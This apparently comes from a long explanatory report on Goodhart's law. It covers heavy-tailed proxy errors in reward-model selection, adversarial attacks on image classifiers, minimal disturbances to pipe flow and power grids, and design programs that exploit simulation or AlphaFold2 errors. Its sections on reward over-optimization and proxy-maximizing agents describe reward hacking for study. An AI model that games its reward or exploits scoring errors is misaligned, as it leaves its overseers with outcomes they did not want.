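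Exponential errors fall between these cases, because each extra unit of error reduces the probability by the same factor, however large the error already is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work through this case in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, for a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1. Beyond a certain threshold, further selection leaves the average true value unchanged.

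Another group of theorems covers optimizers with a KL penalty. If the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily small KL divergence by giving a tiny probability to enormous scores. With the 1/x³ tail, moving a probability of one in 10,000 to scores above a million raises the average by at least 100 and produces a divergence of about 0.003 nats, compared with 0.19 for best-of-two selection. If V is light-tailed, such a small divergence cannot raise its average noticeably, so practically the whole gain is error.

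This part of the argument doesn't require V and X to be independent, but it only proves that such policies exist. As Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, the policy that training reaches depends on the training dynamics. Their measurements of two real reward models mostly looked light-tailed.

They also simulated best-of-n selection with independent errors, for n up to 65,536. With normal errors, true value kept rising as n grew. With most of the moderately heavy-tailed errors, it rose at first and began to fall at around 100 or 1,000 draws. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, selection barely raised true value at any n.

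One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that "catastrophic" suggests an outcome much worse than average, while the theorems describe one no worse than not optimizing at all. I think the objection is fair. Under the heavy-tailed theorem, if errors are independent of value, the effort spent optimizing is wasted and results return to ordinary levels. Optimizing does active harm only if errors are linked to low value.

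Two proxies could correlate equally well with the true goal on ordinary options but differ greatly in how far it is safe to select on them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that if a proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with the true goal and a heavy-tailed error, keeping less than the top 14 percent of options can be counterproductive. If the error is normal, they estimate with a rough formula that the correlation fades at about the top one in 50 billion.

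### When error depends on value

The guarantee for light-tailed errors assumes that the error is independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate this assumption, and they give a simple example in which the guarantee then fails. Let V follow a standard normal distribution. Where V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a variance of 4, and everywhere else it is zero. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V. But very high scores come almost entirely from options with V between −1 and 1, so the average V of the selected options can't grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. By my calculation it is 1, because the normal tail makes very high scores much more likely for options near the top of that range, but the guarantee fails either way.

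Selecting for a high score can also do worse than choosing at random. Gui and colleagues consider a bounded true reward and a score with normal error, where the spread of the error depends on the true reward. As N grows, best-of-N selection converges on options at the reward level with the widest error, because a wider spread matters more at extreme scores than a higher average does. If the worst options have the widest errors, selection ends up choosing them. In four of the six simulations, quality began to fall within 512 draws, and in the worst one it fell below that of random selection. In one of those four, the score still ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly.

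*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that dependence between value and error isn't always harmful. If value and error are jointly normal and value varies more than error, selecting for the proxy keeps raising the true value whatever the correlation between them. The paper's formula for the gain per unit of proxy is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the value, b is the variance of the error and c is now their covariance. The formula also applies when error varies more than value. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, every extra unit of proxy lowers the true value by a quarter of a unit. The paper also constructs a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the value is lowest, and selection then drives the value to its minimum.

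Selecting for a high score can favour failures even when they score lower on average. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both sets of scores are normal, and correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect ones the larger standard deviation. Selection helps at first because of the difference in means, but the highest incorrect score catches up at roughly n = exp(D²/(2S²)), where D is the difference between the means and S the difference between the standard deviations. For D = 2, that is about 3,000 draws if S = 0.5 and about 270,000 if S = 0.4.

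Because that number is so sensitive, a rising curve is weak evidence about what happens with more draws. In simulations with heavy-tailed errors, Gui and colleagues found that quality clearly declined within 512 draws for the heaviest tails. For the least heavy tail, quality was still rising at 512 draws, although their theorem implies that it must eventually fall back to the average of a random draw.

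### Whether real proxies contain such errors

All these calculations start from a stated error. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask whether a test that limits how often a proxy disagrees with human values could rule out the dangerous errors. They model the world as a bounded continuous space, and their test requires the proxy to stay within some tolerance of the true value, except on a set of small probability. However strict the test, some proxy passes and still leads a sufficiently strong optimizer to the worst possible state. They construct this proxy by adding a spike to the true value function at its lowest point, high enough to be the proxy's maximum and as narrow as the test requires.

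This shows that a small measure of failures doesn't guarantee safety under strong optimization. It doesn't show that training tends to produce spikes, and Cross and colleagues describe their construction as not particularly natural.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that the outcome that maximizes a proxy is normally a bad one. They compare an agent that knows nothing about its environment with one that knows it well and maximizes a proxy. A humanoid robot running an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot maximizing an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world to suit that function. In their model, a safe proxy must contain enough information about what the designer wants, and the amount required grows as safe outcomes get rarer and as it gets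 harder to predict which outcomes will be attainable.

How alarming this is depends on the numbers. In their simplest case, suppose that 1 percent of outcomes are safe, one in a million is attainable, and the agent must end in a safe outcome at least half the time. The minimum information needed is then about 2.3 million bits, less than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues consider far larger numbers because they count whole future histories as outcomes. Their main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They relax this by grouping similar outcomes, but values remain unrelated between groups. The result depends heavily on this assumption, since training a proxy on examples is useful only to the extent that values do generalize. They also prove that for any limit on the information, some proxy does better than the uninformed agent if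 the optimizer stays close enough to uninformed behaviour.

Estimating how likely a catastrophic proxy is requires a probability distribution over the proxies that training produces. Cross and colleagues leave finding one as an open problem. They note that neural networks seem to favour simple functions. But they add that a general preference for simplicity isn't enough for an estimate, because the probability it gives to any particular function depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity.

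## Measured gaps in image classifiers, fluid flow and power grids

The flat-boundary formula predicts that random noise must be many times larger than the smallest harmful change before it causes failures. Experiments on image classifiers, pipe flow and power grids test this prediction. They bear on the first two steps of the reassuring argument, which concern how rare the failures are and whether they happen by chance.

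### Noise and attacks on the same pictures

Sutton and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment on Fashion MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), on German traffic signs, and on two large ImageNet networks. The noise columns below give the share of attackable pictures whose label changed under at least one of 2,000 random disturbances.

| Test pictures | Values per picture | Attack succeeded | Noise at 2 times the attack's size | 5 times | 10 times |
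|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 784 | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97% | – | – | 1.4% |

The figures for the three small collections are medians over a few pairs of classes. Across all 45 pairs in CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on an average of 79 percent of pictures, with rates from 70 percent for frogs and ships to almost 100 percent for cats and dogs. The network for cats and dogs was also the easiest to fool with a small change. On average, a successful attack on it was equivalent to shifting each colour value by about 1.6 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

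Sutton and colleagues also prove a limit on what random testing can find. If the boundary near a picture is flat and lies at distance ε, a disturbance drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ around the picture has at most a ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2) chance of crossing it, where n is the number of values in the picture. For a CIFAR-10 picture and noise ten times the attack's size, this bound is about one in ten million, so 2,000 draws should expose at most one picture in 5,000.

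In the experiment, the random draws exposed failures in two in five pictures. Part of the discrepancy with the flat-boundary formula probably comes from the attack, which searched along a single straight line from each picture and so gave only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest failure. If that failure lay at 60 percent of the measured distance, the formula would give 2,000 draws a better than even chance of finding one. On ImageNet, though, the nearest failure would have to lie at less than a tenth of the measured distance on the pictures that noise fooled, so curved boundaries may also contribute.

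The measured gap therefore depends on the quality of the attack as well as on the network. It also gives only limited support to the claim that random noise does not cause failures, since 2,000 draws of the strongest noise were often enough to cause one, and a camera recording 30 frames a second takes that many pictures in 67 seconds.

### A weakness that random tests can find

Sutton and colleagues also construct a case where random testing does reveal the weakness. Two classes each fill a half-ball of radius 1, with the flat faces towards each other. The classifier's boundary runs midway between the faces. In high dimensions, nearly all of a half-ball's volume lies close to its flat face. With 10,000 dimensions, the typical distance is about 0.01.

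If each face is 0.05 from the boundary, noise of length 1 changes the label in fewer than one in a million draws. If the faces touch, it changes the label in about a quarter of draws, and adding dimensions doesn't make this rarer. Sutton and colleagues conclude that the margin between the data and the boundary keeps random tests from finding the weakness.

For any single point, the gap, measured as a ratio of perturbation sizes, is the same with or without a margin, because the boundary is flat in both cases. Without a margin, points lie so close to the boundary that even weak noise pushes them across. Passing a random-noise test is therefore evidence that the data lie some distance from the boundary, although that distance may be far too short to stop an attacker.

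In a related model, Sutton and colleagues prove that a disturbance that pushes one point well across the boundary will also push almost every other point of the same class across it. An optimizer that came upon such a disturbance once could keep using it.

### Larger pictures

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested how the number of dimensions affects attacks on the same pictures. They took three collections of images (photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated images) and shrank them to four sizes between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. For each collection and size, they trained a separate network with every combination of four architectures and four kinds of training or defence, which made 192 networks. For each network, they found how large a change an attacker needed to fool it on 90 percent of the pictures it had classified correctly.

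Larger pictures needed less change per pixel to be misclassified. For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change needed fell from the smallest size to the largest by about sixfold for food pictures and more than twentyfold for AI-generated images, where the task was to name the program that made the picture. On the food pictures, an undefended ResNet50 misclassified after a typical change of 0.9 brightness steps per value at the smallest size and 0.3 at the largest. Training the same network against attacks raised these figures to 4.5 and 1.9 steps.

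Whether this makes the larger pictures more fragile depends on how you measure the change. The largest pictures have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest, so the *total* length of the change more than doubled for both versions of ResNet50, but the pictures became about six times as long by the same measure.

The study measured only attacks, so it gives no measured gap. If the boundaries were flat, the gap at a 1 percent failure rate would be about 48 for the smallest pictures and about 300 for the largest. The networks would also tolerate more noise per pixel in larger pictures, because that tolerance grows with the total distance to the boundary. Tests with noise alone would then show the networks becoming more robust as picture size increased, even though an attacker would need less change per pixel.

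Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also ran attacks that had to produce one particular wrong label. This matters for exploits because usually only some errors would raise a score. Forcing a chosen label took a larger change than causing any error, but the difference was smaller for larger images. No combination of true class and target class was practically unreachable. So for these networks, errors that raise a score would not be much harder to reach than other errors, at least for a search that targets them.

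### The weakest disturbance that makes a pipe flow turbulent

Water moving slowly through a pipe flows smoothly, in layers that slide past one another. Faster flow can become turbulent, which increases friction and makes the water harder to pump. The *Reynolds number*, Re, is the average speed times the pipe's diameter, divided by the fluid's kinematic viscosity (its viscosity divided by its density). As far as anyone can tell, smooth pipe flow recovers from every sufficiently small disturbance, whatever the Reynolds number, so only a disturbance above some minimum size can trigger turbulence.

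The *minimal seed* is the lowest-energy disturbance that triggers turbulence. Marensi, Willis and Kerswell (2018), in *Stabilisation and drag reduction of pipe flows by flattening the base profile*, compared it with random disturbances in simulations of a pipe five diameters long. They made the random disturbances by scattering energy over a range of wavelengths. Some filled the whole pipe, while others occupied a fifth of its length and a third of its circumference. A third group consisted of snapshots of already turbulent flow. The researchers raised the energy of each disturbance until it triggered lasting turbulence.

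The random fields that filled the pipe needed almost 1,000 times as much energy as the minimal seed to trigger turbulence, and the localized ones needed about 100 times as much. Energy grows with the square of speed, so the gap in amplitude is about 30 times for the fields that filled the pipe and 10 times for the localized ones. These figures are for a typical random field. The gap would be smaller at the 1 percent failure rate used above for classifiers.

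Every threshold falls as the Reynolds number rises, roughly in proportion to Re^(−γ), where γ depends on the type of disturbance:

| Disturbance | γ | Fall in threshold energy between Re = 3,500 and Re = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal seed | 2.83 | 20-fold |
| Localized random field | 2.38 | 12-fold |
| Global random field | 2.19 | 10-fold |
| Snapshot of turbulent flow | 2.02 | 8-fold |

The gap therefore widens as the flow gets faster, but the flow also becomes more vulnerable to random disturbances. In 1883 Osborne Reynolds saw turbulence begin at about Re = 2,000 in one set of experiments, and at about 13,000 when he took care to keep disturbances small. Another experimenter later kept the flow smooth up to 100,000 under very tight control. Without such precautions, ordinary random disturbances are enough to cause turbulence, even though a typical one needs hundreds of times the minimum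 energy. The flow in oil and gas pipelines, for example, is generally turbulent.

The localized fields again show that the threshold depends heavily on the distribution of random perturbations. Confining their energy to a small part of the pipe lowered the threshold almost tenfold, without any search for a dangerous shape.

Most of the minimal seed's advantage comes from the flow. The seed starts as thin, tightly packed streaks that lean back against the current. The current tilts them upright, which increases their energy, and spiralling waves then increase it further. By the time the fluid has travelled about three pipe diameters, the disturbance has roughly the same energy as a localized random field just strong enough to trigger turbulence. Slow rolling motions then lift slow fluid away from the wall and carry fast fluid towards it, which amplifies the disturbance again.

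A disturbance doesn't have to match the minimal seed exactly to trigger turbulence, so the failure set near the seed is not tiny. Marensi and colleagues repeated the search at Re = 2,400 while limiting the number of waves allowed along and around the pipe. With a quarter of the original detail, the minimum energy needed to trigger turbulence barely changed. With only a few waves it rose almost tenfold, and with even fewer they could not trigger turbulence.

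They also found that a simulated obstruction, which slowed the fluid in one section of the pipe, could protect the flow against both kinds of disturbance. A weak obstruction had little effect on the thresholds. Above a certain strength, at Re = 5,000, the obstruction prevented both the minimal seed and a random field from triggering turbulence. Turbulence could no longer sustain itself at that point, so no disturbance could cause lasting turbulence, whatever its shape.

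### Random and minimal shocks to a power grid

The generators in an alternating-current grid must turn in step. A sudden shock can knock them out of step. They may then recover by themselves or settle into a state where parts of the grid run at different frequencies and the power goes out. The *basin of attraction* of the synchronized state is the set of conditions from which the grid returns to that state.

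Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, proposed measuring the stability of such systems by the size of this basin. *Basin stability* is the probability that a system returns to the desired state after a random shock, which is one minus the measure of the failure set. To estimate it, one draws shocks at random, simulates each and counts the recoveries. With 500 draws the standard error is below 0.023, even for systems with hundreds of variables. That is accurate enough to compare fragile networks, but 500 recoveries out of 500 would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 0.6 percent.

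Basin stability also depends on the range of shocks sampled. *Multi-node basin stability in complex dynamical networks* (Mitra, Choudhary and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the calculation with two connected oscillators that both normally sit at 2. A shock can move the first oscillator to any value between 0 and 4, and the pair recovers if that value is between 1 and 3, so the basin stability is one half. If shocks could move it only to values between 1.5 and 2.5, the basin stability would be 1, even though the smallest shock that prevents recovery would still have size 1.

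Halekotte and Feudel (2020), in *Minimal fatal shocks in multistable complex networks*, looked for the smallest shock from which a system does not recover. Their model of the British grid has 120 nodes and 165 transmission lines. Half of the nodes, chosen at random, generate power and the rest consume it. A shock changes each node's speed, and its size is the square root of the sum of the squares of these changes. The search begins with random shocks and keeps the smallest fatal one. It then alternates between adjusting the shock's shape to make it more harmful and reducing its size.

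The *minimal fatal shock* they found targets the far north of the grid, where seven nodes, five consumers and two generators, depend on a single line to the rest of the country. These nodes use more power than they produce, so the line is already heavily loaded. The shock slows these seven nodes the most and speeds up others farther away, mainly in the northwest of Great Britain. The northern nodes therefore fall behind the others in their cycle, and the load on the line grows with the lag. By the time all the speeds are nearly back to normal, the load has passed the line's maximum, and the grid then falls out of step.

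Random tests would be unlikely to reproduce this pattern. Mitra and colleagues extend basin stability to shocks that hit several nodes at once, and they sample groups of nodes because testing every group would take too long. A grid of 120 nodes has about 59 billion groups of seven, so a sample of a few thousand would almost certainly miss the seven northern nodes, though many other groups could be dangerous too. Mitra and colleagues suggest choosing the group deliberately for local disturbances or targeted attacks.

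Halekotte and Feudel study the shape of the minimal shock and don't compare its size with that of random shocks, so their results give no ratio to compare with those for pipes. The shape still shows where the grid is weak. When they repeated the search, they found other weak points, mostly where one line joins an outlying area to the rest of the grid. They found similar weak points in 59 networks of plants and pollinators, where the failure is the extinction of species. In a network from Jamaica, the minimal shock eventually wiped out ten species in an outlying branch that had only one link to the main network.

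The events after the first overload are much harder to predict. In the British model, the same northern line always overloaded first, but the slightest change to the minimal shock could lead to a different final state. *Basins of Attraction* (2025), a survey of such systems, also describes work on how the basins' complicated shapes make the outcome of a shock to the British grid uncertain.

### Fragility left behind by good design

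One explanation for such weak points is that designers prepare for the disturbances they expect. In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle named this idea *highly optimized tolerance*. Their best-known example is a forest where sparks are more common in some places than in others. A spark burns every tree connected to the spot where it lands, and a planner arranges the trees and firebreaks to save as many trees as possible on average. The best layouts have many firebreaks where sparks are common and large unbroken stands of trees where sparks are rare. A typical fire then destroys few trees, but a spark that lands in one of the large stands can destroy much of the forest.

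A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose that of every 10,000 disturbances to a system, 9,999 are of a common kind and one is of a rare kind. The designer has one unit of protection to divide between the two kinds, and each disturbance causes a loss of 1/r, where r is the protection against that kind. The designer minimizes the average loss by dividing the protection in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, which gives about 99 percent to the common kind and 1 percent to the rare kind.

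| Division of protection | Loss from the common disturbance | Loss from the rare disturbance | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lowest average loss | 1.01 | 101 | 1.02 |

Optimizing the design halves the average loss but makes the worst loss fifty times larger. The optimized design would do much better in random tests that draw disturbances at their expected frequencies, and this result would hold as long as those frequencies did. But an attacker who could choose the disturbance would much prefer to attack the optimized design.

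This could apply to trained classifiers, since ordinary training minimizes the average error on expected pictures, and perhaps to memory chips, whose designers expect ordinary patterns of use. It also reverses part of the reassuring argument. An optimizer may have made failures rare under the expected distribution by moving them to inputs that seldom occur in it. In that case, their rarity doesn't predict what happens when something else chooses the inputs, such as a second optimizer with its own goal.

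But optimization can't be the general explanation for the gap. Smooth pipe flow has a gap of about 30, and no one designed it. Halekotte and Feudel placed the generators and consumers in their grid at random, so the north was short of power by chance. This kind of fragility can arise from geometry or a system's own dynamics alone.

### What the searches maximized

All the searches for worst cases in these studies were meant to find failures, but some maximized a related quantity instead of failure itself. The attack on the classifiers increased the network's error. Halekotte and Feudel could not calculate how far a shock took the grid beyond the edge of the basin, so they maximized the grid's average departure from the synchronized state. This worked because the failed states lie far from that state. Marensi and colleagues maximized the growth in a disturbance's energy, which turbulence makes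 very large.

Rabin, Caulfield and Kerswell (2011), in *Variational identification of minimal seeds to trigger transition in plane Couette flow*, show how such a search behaves as its limits change. They studied fluid between two parallel plates that slide past each other. For a fixed initial energy, they searched for the disturbance that would grow the most. They simulated the flow forwards in time, then solved a related set of equations backwards to work out how to change the starting disturbance.

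With a budget of 2.2 millionths, in the simulation's units, the best disturbance grew about 1,100-fold and then died away. With 2.3 millionths, the search found a completely different disturbance that made the flow turbulent. When Rabin and colleagues scaled this second disturbance down to the smaller budget and started a new search from it, the search returned to the harmless one. In a wider channel, maximizing energy growth gave what looked like the same minimal seed as an earlier search that had maximized the energy lost to friction.

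Turbulence acted as an exploit in these searches because it raised the score. The optimizer caused it without being instructed to, though not when the budget was slightly too small. This counts against the claim that only a search aimed at failure can reach a rare failure. However, the researchers chose energy growth and friction as scores because they knew turbulence would increase both. The result therefore doesn't show how often failure raises the score on a task chosen for other reasons.

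None of these studies gave a search such a task and counted how often it ended in the failure set. For the British grid, one such task would be to supply every consumer at the lowest cost. A program doing this would decide which generators to run, and so how heavily to load each line. If power were cheaper in the south, the program might push the northern line close to its limit and leave the grid more exposed to a small shock. If the two northern generators were cheaper, it would probably run them harder, and the line would carry less. The minimal fatal shock would start at the same size in both cases.

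## Engineering design programs that exploit errors in their own models

Engineers have long run search programs with ordinary goals like these, such as finding a stiff bracket or a protein that folds into a chosen shape. Nobody built these programs to attack anything. They score each candidate with a model of the physical world, so a bad design that the model overrates is an exploit. If step 4 of the reassuring argument is right, these programs should rarely produce one.

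### How a checkerboard looks stiff

*Topology optimization* decides where to put a limited amount of material so that a part deforms as little as possible under its load. The program divides the available space into small cells and chooses how much material to put in each. It predicts the stiffness of each layout with the *finite element method*, which calculates how far the corners of every cell move and uses a simple formula to estimate the movement inside the cell. The formula makes the equations solvable, but it also limits the shapes a simulated cell can take when it deforms.

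Without precautions, such programs often fill parts of a design with a checkerboard of solid and empty cells. The solid cells touch only at their corners. In a real part, all the force between two of these cells would pass through that one point, and the material around it would stretch or pivot sharply. The simulation also passes force through the shared corner, but its formula cannot represent such a sharp deformation, so the cells resist the load as if they were properly joined. *Robust regularization of topology optimization problems with aposteriori error estimators* (Ovchinnikov, Zorin and Oseledets, 2017) describes this as artificial stiffness at the scale of the mesh, the grid of simulated cells.

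The size of the error is easy to calculate for heat conduction, which obeys similar equations. Suppose a plate is a fine checkerboard of a good conductor, with conductivity 1, and a filler with conductivity 0.001. By a classical result, the plate conducts like a uniform material whose conductivity is the geometric mean of the two, about 0.03. A simulation with one simple square element per cell lets heat pass freely through the corners, so it gives the ordinary average, about 0.5, which is roughly sixteen times the true value.

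A common design rule favors layouts that exploit this error. Factories can rarely make material of intermediate density, so programs penalize it by raising the density to a power when calculating conductivity. With a power of 4, a half-dense cell has a conductivity of 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. A checkerboard uses the same amount of material and appears to conduct eight times as well, but a real checkerboard would conduct only half as well as the penalized half-dense material.

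### Every simulation error improves the score

Pimanov and Oseledets (2017), in *Robust topology optimization using a posteriori error estimator*, study a heated plate that drains its heat through part of its edge. The cost of a design adds up the heat supplied at each point times the temperature there, so a lower cost means a cooler plate. For this problem and many others, including the stiffness of elastic parts, they show that

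true cost = computed cost + (simulation error)².

An earlier paper of theirs, *Regularization of topology optimization problem by the FEM a posteriori error estimator* (2017), derives this as follows. Let u be the true temperature, v the simulated one, and a(u, v) the integral over the plate of the conductivity times the product of their gradients. The true cost is a(u, u), while a(u, v) and a(v, v) both equal the computed cost. The squared error, a(u − v, u − v), expands to a(u, u) − 2a(u, v) + a(v, v), which equals the true cost minus the computed cost.

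A square is never negative, so the computed cost never exceeds the true cost, and every simulation error makes a design look better than it is. This fits the flawed proxy U = V + X, where V is minus the true cost and X is the squared error. A program that minimizes the computed cost gains as much from adding a unit of squared error as from cutting the true cost by a unit.

Pimanov and Oseledets divided a plate into 64 by 64 cells, with enough conductor to fill 40 percent of it. The search started with the conductor spread evenly, so the starting design had no checkerboard. They then recalculated the quantity the search had minimized for each finished design, using finer meshes but leaving the design unchanged. The values below are in units of 10⁻⁵.

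| How the program made the design | Cost on the 64 × 64 mesh | Cost on the 512 × 512 mesh | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy (checkerboard) | 4.57 | 5.25 | 15% |
| Mesh twice as fine | 4.46 | 4.80 | 8% |
| Higher-order elements | 4.72 | 5.03 | 7% |
| Narrow filter | 5.04 | 5.49 | 9% |
| Wide filter | 6.24 | 6.45 | 3% |
| Error estimate in the objective | 4.63 | 4.76 | 3% |

The checkerboard had the second-lowest cost on the coarse mesh and the fourth-lowest on the finest one. Its true cost is probably higher still. On the finest mesh, its estimated error was still about a quarter of its cost, compared with less than 1 percent for the design in the last row. Such estimates aren't reliable for designs with corner contacts, so nobody knows what value its cost would approach on even finer meshes.

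Each remedy for the checkerboards has a drawback. A mesh twice as fine has four times as many elements, which takes more computation, as do higher-order elements, which use a more flexible formula inside each cell. Both changes removed the visible checkerboards but left many solid cells joined only at corners, so the optimizer was still exploiting simulation error. A filter averages the calculated benefit of adding material over neighbouring cells, which discourages rapid alternation between solid and empty cells. The wide filter removed almost all the corner contacts, but it also ruled out so many good designs that the quantity being minimized ended 36 percent above the best result in the table.

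The last remedy adds an estimate of the simulation error to the objective being minimized. The estimate comes mainly from sudden jumps in the simulated heat flow between neighbouring cells, which real heat flow doesn't have. A weight of about 0.1 on this term removed the checkerboards, and about 0.6 also removed the corner contacts. Adding the estimate nearly doubles the computation, and someone has to choose the weight. Ovchinnikov and colleagues had proposed the same idea to minimize an upper bound on the true objective. In their tests, the best results came from very large weights, which prioritize reducing the error over reducing the computed objective.

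They also found that a program can exploit a material that nobody can make. One design with freely varying density had 2.46 times the cost of a plate made entirely of conductor. Rounding every cell to conductor or filler raised the ratio to 7.42.

None of these papers measured how often random layouts have the same simulation error, but we can estimate how often they contain the diagonal contacts that cause it. If each cell is solid with probability 0.4, the four cells around an interior corner form a diagonal contact with probability 2 × 0.4² × 0.6², or about 12 percent. A random 64 by 64 layout would therefore have about 460 such contacts. But a given 8 by 8 block would be a perfect checkerboard in only about three of every 10²⁰ layouts. The optimizer repeated a flaw that is common in random layouts in a pattern that chance would almost never produce.

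This counts against step 4, since the program was not designed to cause errors. It is weaker evidence that optimizers find *rare* weaknesses, because a tester who simulated a few random layouts on two meshes would probably have noticed the problem with corners.

### Confident predictions for proteins that fail

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds. Their sequence largely determines the shape the chain folds into. AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts this shape and gives a confidence score from 0 to 100. Designers can use it in reverse by searching for a sequence whose predicted shape gets a high score.

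Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, used this method to design single chains and rings of identical chains. They started with a random sequence and repeatedly made random changes, generally keeping those that improved a score combining AlphaFold2's confidence with the symmetry of the predicted ring. For chains of 65 to 130 amino acids, successful searches usually settled on a high-confidence design within a few hundred steps.

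The search used only AlphaFold2's outputs for the sequences it tried, not its gradients. A chain of 100 amino acids has 1,900 possible single substitutions, so a few hundred evaluations wouldn't cover even the sequences one substitution away from the starting sequence. If these designs do exploit AlphaFold2, then exploiting it takes a far less elaborate search than the optimizers Stalder and colleagues had in mind for image classifiers.

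Wicky and colleagues chose 150 high-confidence designs and put genes for them into the bacterium *E. coli*. Almost none produced a significant amount of soluble protein, and the median yield was 9 milligrams per litre of culture. Of the few that were slightly soluble, none had both the intended number of chains and the expected internal structure. They suspected that the search had overfitted and produced adversarial sequences, which AlphaFold2 confidently predicts will fold despite their unrealistic physical properties.

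They then kept the *backbones*, the paths that the chains take through space, and replaced the sequences using ProteinMPNN. Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues (2022) had trained this network on known protein structures to propose sequences for a given backbone, as described in *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*. They generated 24 to 48 sequences per backbone with ProteinMPNN and checked them with AlphaFold2.

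| | Original sequences | Rewritten sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Designs tested | 150 | 96 |
| Produced in soluble form at high levels | almost none | 71 |
| Size consistent with the design | – | 50 |
| Number of chains confirmed by a stricter test | – | at least 21 |
| Median soluble yield, mg per litre | 9 | 247 |

Dauparas and colleagues count 73 soluble designs from the same experiment, instead of 71. Wicky and colleagues also solved the crystal structures of seven designs, and all seven structures closely matched the predictions. Many of the backbones were therefore sound, and the original search's errors were mostly in the sequences.

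AlphaFold2's confidence concerns shape, however, and a protein can fail for reasons that have little to do with its predicted shape. *Evaluating zero-shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* (2026) found that most of the failed designs it examined failed because the chains did not remain single. If the score merely ignores solubility, and most random sequences are insoluble, a search could end with insoluble proteins because it never removed them, without exploiting anything.

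Other predictors provide evidence that the search also exploited real errors in AlphaFold2. An updated version of RoseTTAFold, a separate prediction network, did not make confident predictions for most of the original sequences but did for almost all of the rewritten ones. *AlphaDesign* (Jendrusch, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern with an evolutionary search. Predictions from a third network, ESMFold, diverged further from AlphaFold2's for the original sequences as the chains got longer. Rewriting the sequences improved the agreement for 92 percent of single-chain designs and raised the predicted solubility of 99 percent. In bacteria, 17 of 88 rewritten designs blocked their target toxin.

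None of these studies measured how many random sequences would have passed the same confidence thresholds and then failed in the laboratory. *Folding the unfoldable 2* (Orr and Bateman, 2026) comes closest. It ran AlphaFold2 on 644 random sequences of up to 200 amino acids, with the same mix of amino acids as natural proteins. The average confidence was 54, compared with 85.5 for real proteins. Very short random sequences often scored high, but above a length of 100, scores separated random sequences from real ones well. Confident mistakes are therefore probably uncommon among random sequences similar in length to most of Wicky's designs, though we cannot tell from an average whether they make up one in a hundred or one in a million.

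### When rewriting the sequence isn't enough

Goverde, Pacesa and colleagues (2024), in *Computational design of soluble and functional membrane protein analogues*, tried to make soluble versions of proteins that normally sit in cell membranes. They used AlphaFold2's gradients to find sequences for the target shapes, but none of the designs was soluble. This time the standard ProteinMPNN didn't help, because it put water-repelling amino acids on the surface, as in the membrane proteins it had seen in training. Pushing it towards water-attracting ones helped only marginally. After the researchers retrained it on soluble proteins alone, 10 of 13 designs for one shape and 13 of 15 for another were soluble.

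Rewriting was even less successful for β-solenoids, proteins that wind into a coil of flat strands. In *Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution*, Pretorius, Nikov and colleagues (2025) used a genetic algorithm to search for these and two other kinds of solenoid. The algorithm mutates a pool of sequences and breeds from those with the highest scores. The score combined AlphaFold2's confidence with the output of a second network that recognizes solenoids. Each sequence consisted of identical repeats, and ProteinMPNN rewrote it before the laboratory test.

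Five of the six α-solenoids, which are built from helices, behaved as intended. All 12 β-solenoids failed, as did all six designs that mixed the two structures. Yet 99 percent of the backbones from the search had passed a check with AlphaFold2, and its confidence did not differ significantly between the designs that worked and those that failed. Pretorius and colleagues suspect that some of the backbones were themselves adversarial. They also suggest that sticky strand edges, exposed ends and slow folding contributed, so errors in AlphaFold2 may not explain every failure.

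In *AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures*, Pratt, Elliott and colleagues (2025) measured how often this error appears without a search. They generated 78 sequences by repeating short random strings of amino acids ten times. AlphaFold2 predicted that 32 of them would fold into β-solenoids, with a confidence above 80 for 16 and above 90 for six. They didn't make the proteins, but many of the predicted structures look physically implausible. Some stack negatively charged amino acids in the core, where they would repel each other. On a standard test of plausibility, 20 of the 32 scored below a threshold that all seven real β-solenoids used for comparison passed.

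At that rate, 20 random repeats would have about a 99 percent chance of including at least one β-solenoid predicted with confidence above 80. The error is common among repeated sequences, which is where the genetic algorithm was searching. That may be why some of its β-solenoid searches finished in as few as five generations. So the first two steps of the reassuring argument fail here, and the case provides little evidence about whether an optimizer can find rare errors.

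The newer AlphaFold3 predicted even more β-solenoids (44) for the same 78 sequences, but only two had a confidence above 80. A search that maximized AlphaFold3's confidence would therefore gain much less from this mistake.

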